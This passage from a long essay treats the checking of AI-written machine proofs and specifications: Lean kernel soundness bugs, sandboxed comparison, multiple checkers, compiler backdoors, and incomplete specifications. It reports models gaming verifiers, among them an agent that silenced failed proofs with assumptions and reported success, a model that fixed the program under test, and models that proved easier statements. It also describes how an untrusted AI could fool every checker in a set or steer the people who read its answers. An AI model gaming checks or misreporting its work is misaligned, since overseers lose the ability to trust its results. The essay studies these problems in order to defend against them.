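The second case supports de Moura's argument. The third looks more like Knight and Leveson's result, because two separately developed programs accepted the same bogus proof. This could happen because both programmers found the same point difficult or because one followed the other's design, and Philipp's paired checkers run the same risks. Overall, using different checkers worked well, since for every fault in the table, an up-to-date copy of at least one other checker probably gave the right result.

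However, most of these exploits targeted the official kernel, and an attacker who knows that the consumer uses three checkers will look for a proof that fools all three. The one-in-a-trillion calculation doesn't apply to such an attacker. Suppose an AI system needs 100 hours to find an exploit for the first checker and 200 hours to find one for the second. Finding both takes 300 hours, because the efforts add rather than multiply. The attacker must then combine the exploits into one proof. This may be impossible, since the part that fools one checker must also get past the other, but the Collatz file shows that it sometimes works.

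If the consumer requires every checker to accept a proof, adding checkers increases the number of valid proofs rejected, but the added protection against an attacker is usually worth it.

### Keeping the check out of the producer's reach

Lean's developers wrote comparator for a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems, and the manual now recommends it for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". The consumer writes a *challenge file* that states the theorem with a `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean's *Comparator* page describes what happens next:

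1. The tool builds the producer's file inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change. Any code in the producer's file runs here.
2. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it compares the proved statement, and every definition that the statement uses, with the consumer's challenge file.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms that the consumer permits.
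5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel again, and through nanoda if the consumer asks for it.

The tool avoids loading the files in which Lean normally stores compiled proofs. Lean copies those files almost directly into memory, so an attacker could use a malformed one to attack the program that reads it.

This separation makes many bugs harmless. The kernel bug that Hulin found could be exploited only by a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. According to release notes from Lean (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to cheat, and comparator was not affected. The 10 August release (Lean, 2026) included six fixes for confirmed or possible soundness bugs. Only two of these bugs, including the Collatz bug, affected users of comparator. According to the release notes, nanoda would normally protect these users. However, the Collatz file got around that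 protection.

The consumer still has to trust a lot. The challenge file and the libraries it imports must be right. The sandbox must be secure, which depends on the operating system and the hardware. The instructions include a workaround for a known weakness in the current sandbox. The comparison in step 3 must work correctly, and at least one kernel must reject any bogus proof. The consumer must also not have built the producer's file beforehand, because the build could have altered the challenge file.

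One Hacker News commenter expected AI systems to try tampering with the channel that distributes a checker more often than they would look for soundness bugs. Frequent updates fix known bugs quickly but give an attacker more chances to release a harmful version.

### A public arena for kernels

In January 2026, Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena, a shared test for Lean's checkers. It runs each checker on invalid proofs it should reject, valid proofs it should accept, and corner cases with no agreed answer. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and last by speed. Little more than an hour after the announcement, a user asked in the same discussion (Breitner 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*) about an invalid declaration that the checker nanoda accepted.

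The main checkers now do very well. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* reports that version 4.35.0 of Lean's kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* reports that nanoda also rejected all 97, accepted 148 valid proofs and declined the other two. Nanoda checked Mathlib in 16 minutes, compared with 34 for the official kernel, so it is fast enough to run as a second check. However, the arena counts any failure by nanoda as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would be scored as correct.

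A perfect score shows that a checker withstands the attacks in the collection, but it is weaker evidence about new ones, because developers add tests as they learn about bugs. An older results page, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, lists only 49 invalid proofs, about half the current number. That checker is also a modified copy of nanoda, so it adds little diversity. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a more independent program, which its developer wrote from scratch. It recalculates some facts about data types that the exported proof already states, so a dishonest producer cannot mislead it by misstating them. It accepted none of the invalid proofs but declined two, along with three valid ones.

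The August bugs also led the developers to add checks inside the official kernel. When a user defines a data type, the kernel generates rules for reasoning about it. It previously accepted these rules without checking them, but now it checks them too, according to the September release notes (Lean, 2026). It also limits the size of the numbers it will compute, so a short hostile proof can no longer make it fill the computer's memory.

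### Proving the checker correct

A proof about the checker can exclude bugs that tests and second opinions can miss. The person writing the proof defines the rules of the logic mathematically, then shows that the program accepts only what those rules allow. If the program omits a necessary check, the proof should fail at that point. Cai and colleagues found the wrap-around bug in the Linux checker this way.

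*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. Because Lean is also a proof assistant, Carneiro could prove theorems about the checker's code, and this work had already uncovered one soundness bug. So far the proofs cover only parts of the kernel. Proving the rest matters because the faulty code behind the Collatz bug had been copied into Lean4Lean.

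Proving a Lean checker correct in Lean seems circular, because Lean has to check the proof. The circularity is less serious if people write the proof honestly, since they are unlikely to hit an obscure kernel bug by accident exactly where the checker is wrong. This reassurance doesn't hold if an untrusted AI system writes the proof, so the consumer should also run the proof through other checkers.

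Verification of HOL Light, whose logic is much simpler, has gone further. In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved its kernel sound, including the rules for introducing definitions, which had let contradictions into early versions of HOL. They then produced an implementation in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that the implementation follows the kernel's rules. Candle, a later system, extends the guarantee to the machine code of a working version of HOL Light. Any theorem Candle prints follows from the axioms, provided that the computer's behavior matches its mathematical description. The consumer no longer has to trust the source code or the compiler, but must still trust the hardware, the description of the processor and the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof.

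### Putting less in the kernel

Paulson would give the checker less to do. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, he responds to the Collatz file by arguing that Lean's designers put too much into the kernel. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that a monstrous new one might turn up tomorrow.

Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types and evaluates recursive functions, but HOL Light's kernel does neither. In HOL Light, ordinary programs outside the kernel construct data types from simpler ideas and derive their properties using the kernel's basic rules. If one of those programs omits a check on a parameter, it fails to derive the property rather than producing a false theorem. The July bug was in the kind of code that HOL Light keeps outside its kernel. The same is at least partly true of the two August bugs that did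 not involve the runtime, because they arose from the more elaborate rules of Lean's logic.

In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) also objects to storing complete proofs. Under the LCF architecture, a protected type guarantees that every theorem came from the kernel's rules, so he considers tens of megabytes of stored proof a waste of memory. He prefers proof texts that people can read. A human reader might have noticed that the Collatz "disproof" contained no argument about a number that never reaches 1.

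Paulson concedes that the LCF architecture leaves no proof for a second checker to examine and makes the consumer depend on the programming language. A hostile producer can exploit that dependence because its proof script is often a program that runs in the same process as the kernel, and most languages have features or bugs that can break the barrier between the two. Longer proofs are also harder to read. A commenter on Hacker News complained that the Lean proofs behind OpenAI's recent mathematical results ran to tens of thousands of uncommented lines, which could hide another exploit.

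Paulson suggests translating a proof into another proof assistant as a way to check it a second time without stored proofs. In his experience, AI systems can do this easily if the proof is clearly structured. The translated proof would have to satisfy a different kernel with different rules, where an exploit that depends on Lean's data types would have no equivalent. However, translation can change the meaning of the statement being proved, so somebody would have to compare the two versions.

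The choice therefore depends on the threat. A small kernel gives an attacker fewer places to look for flaws, and a stored proof lets the consumer use many checkers. HOL Light combines these to some extent, because it has a small kernel and programmers have made it record its proofs for other systems to check.

### The compiler below the checker

Reading every line of a checker's source code is not enough to know what the running program does, because the compiler that translated it into machine code could have changed its behavior. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler designed to do this. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a backdoor. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added the code that made both changes, so the new compiler would make them too.

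Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anybody who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler. He concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not create themselves, even if they have read its source.

The same trick could make a compiled proof checker accept one particular false claim. David A. Wheeler later developed a test called *diverse double-compiling*. The consumer compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler doesn't contain the trick and always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the original compiler bit for bit. A difference reveals a problem, but the test can miss the trick if the second compiler contains it too. Candle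 instead relies on its theorem about the machine code itself.

Accidental errors in the layers beneath a proof checker's kernel have been more common than deliberate ones. Lean's official kernel uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic with very large numbers. Old versions of GMP had bugs that could make Lean accept false results in rare cases, so Lean has required a newer version since August 2026. Kernels that don't use GMP would have caught such errors.

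Programs verified in Lean depend on the same lower layers. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes how a Claude agent tested a verified compression program with more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean. It also found that a hostile file could crash or stall an unverified part of the program.

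### Calculations inside proofs

A compiler can also enter the trusted computing base through the proof itself. Suppose a proof depends on a long calculation returning "true". The kernel can carry out the calculation by following the definitions, which is slow but requires no extra trust. Lean can also compile the calculation, run it as ordinary machine code, and add the answer as an axiom. This is much faster, but the kernel can't check the answer.

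The result is then wrong if the compiler makes a mistake. Many functions also have two versions, a definition for proofs and faster code for running programs, and the result can be wrong if they disagree. The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on such a disagreement. For one extreme input, a function that extracts part of a text returned an empty text according to its definition but the whole text when compiled. Trail of Bits discovered the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers fixed the related memory error in about three hours and the mismatch in five days.

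Since version 4.29, Lean has created a separate axiom for every compiled calculation, so a consumer can see each one by listing the axioms. Neither lean4checker nor comparator can verify these axioms. According to the manual, compiled calculation is still generally trustworthy inside well-tested tools that use it for a fixed purpose, because it adds only a limited amount of trusted code. But a producer who can choose any calculation could attack any function that has a separate fast version. A consumer who doesn't trust the producer should therefore leave these axioms off the list that comparator permits, and accept slower proofs.

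### Could the logic itself be inconsistent?

Even a perfectly implemented checker would be useless if the rules of its logic led to a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that any proof of the logic's consistency has to assume something more than the logic itself.

The usual method is to build a *model*, a collection of mathematical objects in which all the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to other truths. False isn't true in any model, so nobody can derive it. But building the model requires larger sets than the logic can prove to exist. John Harrison, for example, used the full HOL Light system to prove the consistency of a version without the axiom that there are infinitely many objects. To prove the full system consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides a much larger set. Proving the enlarged system consistent would require a further assumption,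 and so on.

Lean needs stronger assumptions than HOL Light because its logic has an endless series of levels, each containing the ones below it. Carneiro's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), models the logic of the version then in use with standard set theory and *inaccessible cardinals*, infinities so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. Most set theorists think it is consistent to assume these cardinals exist, because decades of work have produced no contradiction, but they have no proof of this that is free of assumptions.

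A producer that found a contradiction in these axioms could deceive every correct checker for Lean's logic, so adding more checkers would not help. Such a contradiction would also be one of the most important discoveries in the history of mathematics. The attacks of 2026 were much more ordinary. Lean's developers described the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not in the underlying theory, and they could repair it by adding the missing check.

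## Does the proved statement say what was meant?

Suppose a consumer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification:

> For every input list, the output is in ascending order.

A program that always returns the empty list meets it, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is very short, and every sound checker will accept it. The consumer can repair the specification by adding a second requirement:

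> The output is a rearrangement of the input.

For the input [3, 1, 2], only [1, 2, 3] meets both requirements. Every input has only one valid output, because there is only one way to arrange a collection of numbers in ascending order. The producer can choose only the sorting method.

The first specification was *incomplete*. Every correct sorting program satisfies it, but so do some useless programs. A *wrong* specification excludes correct programs. For example, if the consumer requires each number to be greater than the one before it, no rearrangement of [2, 2] can meet that requirement. An honest producer will discover this mistake when the proof fails, but an incomplete specification only makes the proof easier. Even if the consumer's specification is right, the producer may have *altered* it before proving it, for instance by adding the condition that the input list is empty.

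*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Sergey, 2026) describes the extreme cases of specifications that are too weak. If a specification applies only to inputs that satisfy "false", every program meets it, because no such inputs exist. If it requires only that the output satisfy "true", any output is acceptable. A specification can also be too detailed. "The output is whatever merge sort returns" specifies the right result by naming a program, so the reader has to know that merge sort is correct.

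### Where auditors found the bugs

In 2011, researchers tested eleven C compilers on randomly generated programs. One was CompCert, whose optimising stages have machine-checked proofs. The researchers found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. They did find six faulty translations in CompCert's front end, which had no proof. CompCert's formal description of one processor also left out the maximum size of a number in an instruction. The next tool in the chain caught the oversized numbers, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

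Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the unverified surroundings, mostly the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
- Two were in specifications.
- Three were in the verification tools.

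Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, although unverified systems often have bugs there. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered, but Fonseca and colleagues caution that they studied only three research prototypes.

Many of the eleven bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. One system's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Another bug is harder to classify. A function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, so the function could meet its specification and still crash.

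One of the specification bugs resembles the sorting example. Suppose a client sends a request to add 1 to a shared counter, receives no reply and sends the request again. The server should recognise the repeated request and add 1 only once. The servers in a system called IronFleet did this, but their specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.

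IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap. They had set out to prove *linearizability*, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like a single server handling one request at a time. As they understood the term, it did not require ignoring repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

A more alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool, not in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. The tool read only the first message in the verifier's report and ignored a second one about the prover crashing, so it reported success for any program, including one that asserted "false".

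The verified compression program from the previous section, lean-zip, is a similar case. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, its tester, Kiran Gopinathan, quotes one of its main theorems, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. Taken alone, this theorem would also hold for a program that never changes the data. It also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, but an attacker can send any file.

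Gopinathan's agent found a 156-byte archive whose header vastly overstates the size of its contents. The unverified part of lean-zip that reads headers never compared the stated size with the size of the file. If the stated size is several exabytes, the program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. If it is 2^64 − 1, the largest possible number, Lean's runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the total wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. The crash came from a missing requirement, and the overflow from a false assumption about the trusted runtime.

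### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, Cryspen and Symbolic Software disagreed publicly over what had been proved about libcrux, Cryspen's verified library of cryptographic programs. Symbolic Software, which audits cryptography, reported several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) objects to marketing that called libcrux "formally verified" and promised "the highest level of assurance".

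Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that two recent bugs were in unverified code and that he had introduced one of them himself. He described libcrux as a young, only partly verified library whose documentation listed what had been proved. He also wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code.

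He also described nine years of experience with an older library, HACL*, which has 245,000 lines of verified source code. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the library's 1,800 lines of unverified support code.

Symbolic Software responded with three more bugs, this time in the specifications and proofs. The clearest one concerns ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, it calculates 3329x / 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and then discarding the remainder. With d = 1, the divisor is 2, so the program should add 1:

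> x = 0: (0 + 1) / 2 gives 0
> x = 1: (3329 + 1) / 2 gives 1665

The specification added 1664 instead:

> x = 0: (0 + 1664) / 2 gives 832
> x = 1: (3329 + 1664) / 2 gives 2496

The number 1664 belongs in the reverse calculation, which divides by 3329, and somebody had apparently copied it from there. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", the program that users run always had the right formula.

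Trying to complete the proof should have exposed this error. The program and its specification gave different answers, so the proof would have failed, and somebody would then have had to decide which was wrong. But the build settings made the proof tool *admit* the relevant files, meaning it accepted their proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software argues that finished proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition, but this seems mistaken, because the program did not match its specification.

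The third bug was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. The project's status table listed the lemma's file as fully verified, but the file's header did not, and the default settings accepted its proofs without checking them.

The first two bugs in the table below are the ones Bhargavan acknowledged. The others were reported by Symbolic Software or in its founder's longer study, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026). ML-DSA is a digital signature method.

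| Bug | Where it lay | Effect on the running program |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty substitute for a processor-specific instruction | Unverified surroundings | Wrong output on some platforms |
| Extra processing of a signing key | Unverified wrapper | Present in the program |
| Counter that returns to zero, so a number meant for one use repeats | Unverified surroundings | Can expose messages or allow forgeries |
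| Missing check for an all-zero shared secret | Unverified surroundings | Can make session keys predictable |
| Two departures from the ML-DSA standard | Unverified surroundings | Present in the signature verifier |
| Wrong constant in ML-KEM | Specification | None, the program was right |
| Missing conversion step in ML-KEM | Specification | None, the program was right |
| 12-bit numbers said to fit in one bit | Unchecked proof, so in effect an assumption | None reported |
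| Wrong multiplication rule in ML-DSA | Specification, which made some assumed axioms unsound | None reported |

Kobeissi counts 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Each side is partly right. None of the listed bugs shows that a program with a completed, checked proof gave a wrong answer, so Bhargavan's statement holds if "verified code" means only such programs. But users couldn't tell from the status table which proofs the tool had checked. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen reruns verification before every change and each change must "reverify all the code". Symbolic Software found no automatic run that turned on the full check for the slowest files. Both statements could be accurate if the automatic runs included those files but accepted their proofs without checking them.

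Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon but thinks the two projects handled them very differently. He recommends documenting exactly what the proofs cover and running every proof automatically.

### Proving something easier

The false lemma in libcrux was probably an accident. Training can lead an AI model to something similar without anybody making a mistake.

A reward for passing the verifier also rewards shortcuts, just as it rewards exploiting a kernel bug. For example, many verifiers let users write "assume false" while a proof is unfinished, and then accept every step after it.

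Philipp cites two such cases. In one, a coding agent used an assumption to silence the parts of a proof that had failed, then reported success. In the other, a model in an academic project learned to use "assume false".

The LessWrong post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026) describes a model that changed the program instead. An early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that the test had passed. A proof about the corrected program would have been just as irrelevant to the original.

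A model can also prove something other than what it was asked to prove. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that models sometimes replace a problem with one that is easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent, which they sometimes aren't. Jones prefers models that show their reasoning, because he can see how they interpreted his question.

Bugs in the tools can also hide an unfinished proof. In April 2025, a user noticed that some published proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were not proofs. In an old version of Lean, a failed search command could fill a gap with `sorry` without a warning. Listing the axioms would have revealed the `sorry`, according to *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started on the Lean community's forum.

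These cases don't show how often models cheat. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who reviews AI-written Lean code by hand, had not yet seen a model try to change how Lean interprets its input. But changing a statement is much easier than finding a bug in a kernel, so a consumer should expect to see changed statements first.

### Pollack's question

Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) separates two questions that a reader has to answer about such a proof: "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A checker can settle only the first, because the second requires comparing a formal statement with an idea in somebody's head.

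Pollack's reader doesn't need to read the whole proof. If the checker is sound, the reader needs only:

1. the assumptions that the proof uses;
2. the formal statement of the theorem;
3. every definition in the statement, the definitions that those definitions use, and so on.

For the sorting program, the third item includes the definition of "rearrangement". If someone had defined it as "contains only numbers from the input", the empty list would pass again, even though the specification would look the same.

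Pollack thought this task was no harder than understanding what a conventional paper claims. That is plausible for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement uses only whole numbers, powers and addition, but less so for an obscure lemma in a new paper. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow argued that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that such a lemma matched its Lean version, even if the author was honest and helpful. Perhaps only the author has studied the lemma's formal statement, whereas many people have studied those of famous conjectures.

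The reader also depends on the software that displays the statement. Proof assistants store formulas as data structures and print them as text, and many let users define new notation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* shows the proof assistant ACL2 accepting 1 + 1 = 3 after a user changes the meaning of "+" with a command that requires the user's trust. A kernel can't catch this kind of problem because it checks the stored formula, not the printed text that the person reads.

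Freek Wiedijk called a system *Pollack-consistent* if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints, as Kubota explains in a message to users of the proof assistant Isabelle. HOL Light had trouble with this test, despite its very small kernel. A system could also pass the test and still mislead every reader if it swapped "true" and "false" both when printing and when reading.

### Fixing the statement and listing the assumptions

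Frozen specifications and Lean's comparator, both described earlier, keep the producer from altering the statement, but they cannot correct a mistake the consumer made in it. Philipp says freezing a specification protects its integrity but doesn't guarantee its correctness, and Rute makes the same point about the challenge files that comparator uses.

It still helps if the consumer writes the statement. The LessWrong participant who reviews AI-written code also writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors will be his own and, he hopes, random, not chosen by a producer.

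A list of assumptions deals with a different problem, which is skipped proofs. Philipp's list of trusted components also records each skipped proof and the reason for it. A program compares this list with the skipped proofs in the code and stops if they differ. A similar check on libcrux would have revealed the admitted files.

However, an automatic list may not include conditions inside the theorem. The theorem "If the input list is empty, the program sorts it" needs no unusual axiom, so Lean's list of axioms would look normal. Rute mentions a subtler version, in which contradictory variables appear before the theorem. No input can then meet the theorem's conditions, so any conclusion can be proved. To catch this, somebody has to read the conditions and check whether any real input satisfies them.

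### Testing a specification

Specifications can be tested too, and a failed test shows what the specification leaves out. Suppose an AI model proposes that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order and contain every element of the input. For the input [3, 1, 2], this specification allows [1, 2, 3, 10] as well as [1, 2, 3].

Nik Swamy and Shuvendu Lahiri proposed small tests that a verifier must prove from the specification alone, without running the program. One such test is that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. Here the proof fails because the specification also allows other outputs. Sergey reports that the method works well in verifiers such as Dafny, where an automatic solver handles most small tests in milliseconds. The same budget covered dozens of tests in Dafny but only three or four in Lean.

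Sergey's group therefore divided each test into three questions about an input and its intended output:

- Does the specification apply to this input?
- Does it accept the intended output?
- Does it reject every other output?

One counterexample is enough to answer "no" to the third question, and random testing can often find one quickly. With the empty list as input, the random generator soon tried [0] as an output. The faulty specification accepted it, because [0] is in order and contains every element of an empty list. Sergey reports that this method found incomplete specifications in 10 per cent of the cases in leading benchmarks for verified code generation. High scores on these benchmarks may therefore come partly from programs that do less than the task required.

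These tests require somebody to know the intended output. A random search may miss the one input that matters, and it is poorly suited to requirements of the form "there exists a number such that...", because failing to find such a number in finitely many tries doesn't show that none exists. The third question also assumes only one right answer. A route planner may have several equally short routes to choose from, and a good specification should accept all of them.

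Fonseca and colleagues tested specifications with a tool that disables parts of a verified program at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may not require the missing part, and a person has to decide whether that matters. The tool rediscovered IronFleet's gap after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on which function the developers chose for it to change.

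Lahiri calls the wider problem *intent formalization*, which means turning an informal wish into a specification a machine can check. AI models can propose specifications, and tests can eliminate many bad ones. Sergey thinks people are still better than machines at writing clean specifications from informal descriptions, but reading formal specifications takes considerable training. He warns against leaving this work to language models without a reliable way to check the results.

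### Can "harm" be specified like memory safety?

Necula and Lee could specify memory safety in a few formulas because computers have numbered addresses. At every step, a program either reads a permitted address or doesn't, and two people with the same instruction and list of permitted addresses will agree about which it did. Nobody expects the specification to cover anything beyond memory safety.

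People can specify many particular harms in the same way. For example, a specification might require that a pump never give a patient more than 10 milligrams of a painkiller per hour. A pump that never delivers anything satisfies it, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. The hospital can add a minimum dose, but the specification still doesn't cover allergies, other medicines or the possibility that a nurse has connected the pump to the wrong patient. Each new requirement can be precise, and a checker can verify it if the model of the pump and the patient is good enough.

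A specification of sorting is complete once it requires the output to be in order and a rearrangement of the input, because only one answer then satisfies it, and that is the one the consumer wanted. We can't tell in the same way whether a specification of "harmless" is complete, because nobody has a complete definition to compare it with. Testing the specification on examples helps only where people agree about the right verdict. They will agree that a fatal overdose is harmful, but they may disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by respecting a refusal of treatment, and the specification has to take one side or leave the case open. Even IronFleet's developers and auditors disagreed about what a technical term in their own field required.

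A specification of harm also has to describe more of the world. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* asks how much of a nuclear reactor's physics should be part of a theorem about its control program. A detailed description of the reactor may be as hard to review as the program. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. A proof can connect the implementation to the specification, but the other gaps, which are small for memory safety, are most of the problem for harm.

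Miranda (2026) concludes in *Asking the Right Question* that, in overseeing AI agents, the verifier should check the answer and a person should check the question. He suspects that deciding what we want may be the one part of the work people cannot hand over. A person who checks the question can still miss something, as Cryspen's experts did with a single constant, even though they had a published standard to compare it with.

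## What can be done with checked outputs alone?

Even a flawless checker is useful only to someone who knows what to ask for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, explored this problem in a fictional dialogue. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for a far more intelligent system to do harm through its answers. When Alice proposes sealing the machine in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link, Bob replies that it can manipulate whoever receives the answers. She then limits each answer to a few bits. But if one bit tells people which of two policies is better for the world, they cannot check it, and a hostile system could use it to steer them.

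In Alice's last design, people choose a statement in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. The AI sends a proof to a checker, which prints 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Thermite then destroys the checker, so nobody reads the proof. If the checker is sound, the AI cannot obtain a 1 for a statement that has no proof, and can only influence the output by withholding a proof that it could have given.

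Bob agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He wants something that would protect people from the next superintelligent AI, and nobody knows which theorem would do that. He says that if MIRI had always had such a machine, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own work would be perhaps a month ahead, because most of it is finding out what to prove. The AI could suggest theorems itself, but then it would be helping to design future AI systems and could hide a trick in the design.

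### Theorems that people already want

Bob's objection applies better to a field that is still looking for its basic concepts than to software. Suppose an operating system is already in use, and its developers have formally defined what it means for one program to read another's memory without permission. They can then state the theorem, that this never happens, before involving the AI. Even a one-bit answer is useful, because people wrote the code and the AI only has to report whether the theorem holds.

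There is good evidence that such theorems are worth having. Random testing found bugs in other compilers but none in the verified stages of CompCert. ARIA estimates that the purely technical attacks it hopes to prevent account for a large share of the cost of cyberattacks. In mathematics, checked proofs save referees time. In the experimental sciences, a proof can cover the calculations in a paper but not the measurements.

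None of this would satisfy Bob. Verified servers would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into other computers or for thieves to steal a powerful model, but they wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous system on its own machines. People who expect great benefits from verified software mostly apply a lower standard than his, so both assessments can be right.

The amount of work that proofs required used to be an objection in its own right. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 27 person-years, or roughly five hours per line. By 2026, AI agents could prove competition programs correct for little more than a dollar each, and Philipp's agents had built verified proof checkers. We can't infer from these results what it would cost to verify another kernel like seL4. The parts of a kernel share data, so a proof about one part has to take account of the others, whereas each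 competition problem stands alone. The agents also save work mostly in finding proofs, and people still have to decide what to prove, as Bob pointed out.

### True claims without a usable proof

Some safe programs can never pass a given gate. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes one that he and Adam Yedidia built as a Turing machine, a simplified mathematical model of a computer, with 7,918 states that each have a few rules for what to do next. The machine runs forever if a certain theory about very large infinite sets is consistent, but nobody can prove from the usual axioms of set theory that it runs forever.

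An added instruction could erase the disk if the machine ever stops. The resulting program is safe if the theory is consistent, but a checker that permits only the usual axioms will never accept a proof that it is safe. The consumer could permit the theory's consistency as an extra axiom, and so trust a little more, but it would be easier to use a different program. A gate excludes particular programs, and a producer can often do the same job with another that is easier to prove safe, for instance by adding a run-time test.

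The length of proofs is a more practical problem. Gödel's methods provide an extreme example. Let T be a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and consider this sentence:

> No proof of this sentence in T has fewer than 10^100 symbols.

Suppose the sentence had a proof in T shorter than 10^100 symbols. Then T could also prove that this short proof exists, which would refute the sentence and contradict the assumption that T is consistent. So the sentence is true. It also has a proof in T, because there are only finitely many shorter texts, and T can prove for each one that it is not a proof of the sentence. But any proof in T must have at least 10^100 symbols, far more than would fit in the universe. Adding the consistency of T as an axiom turns the argument in this paragraph into a short proof of the sentence.

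Real problems can also have very long proofs. A *Pythagorean triple* is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that every number from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour if n is at most 7,824, but not if n is 7,825 or more.

The two halves of this result need very different certificates. For 7,824, the certificate is a list of colours that takes up 978 bytes at one bit per number, and a short program can check every triple. For 7,825, a SAT solver had to rule out every colouring, and its proof took up about 200 terabytes. Reading it at a gigabyte per second would take more than two days, which is acceptable for a mathematical result but too slow for an operating system loading a program. A much shorter proof may exist, but the consumer can only check a proof that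 somebody has found. Heule's team also produced a 68-gigabyte version from which a program can regenerate the full proof, so a consumer can save storage by doing more computation.

### Answers that nobody can specify

Making proofs easier to produce will not help with questions that have no agreed specification. Suppose a town asks an AI system whether to build a flood barrier or move people to higher ground. A checker can confirm the arithmetic in the budget. With a model of the river, it can also confirm that the barrier would hold back a flood of a given height. But it can't confirm that the town should build the barrier, because residents disagree about how much their homes, taxes and safety matter.

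The same is true of most strategy. In a game with fixed rules, "this strategy always wins" is an exact claim that can be proved, but in a negotiation or an election, people can invent new moves and change their goals. Persuasion is harder still, because a specification would have to define which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable. A gate that lets through only checked outputs therefore blocks much of what governments and companies would want from a very capable AI system.

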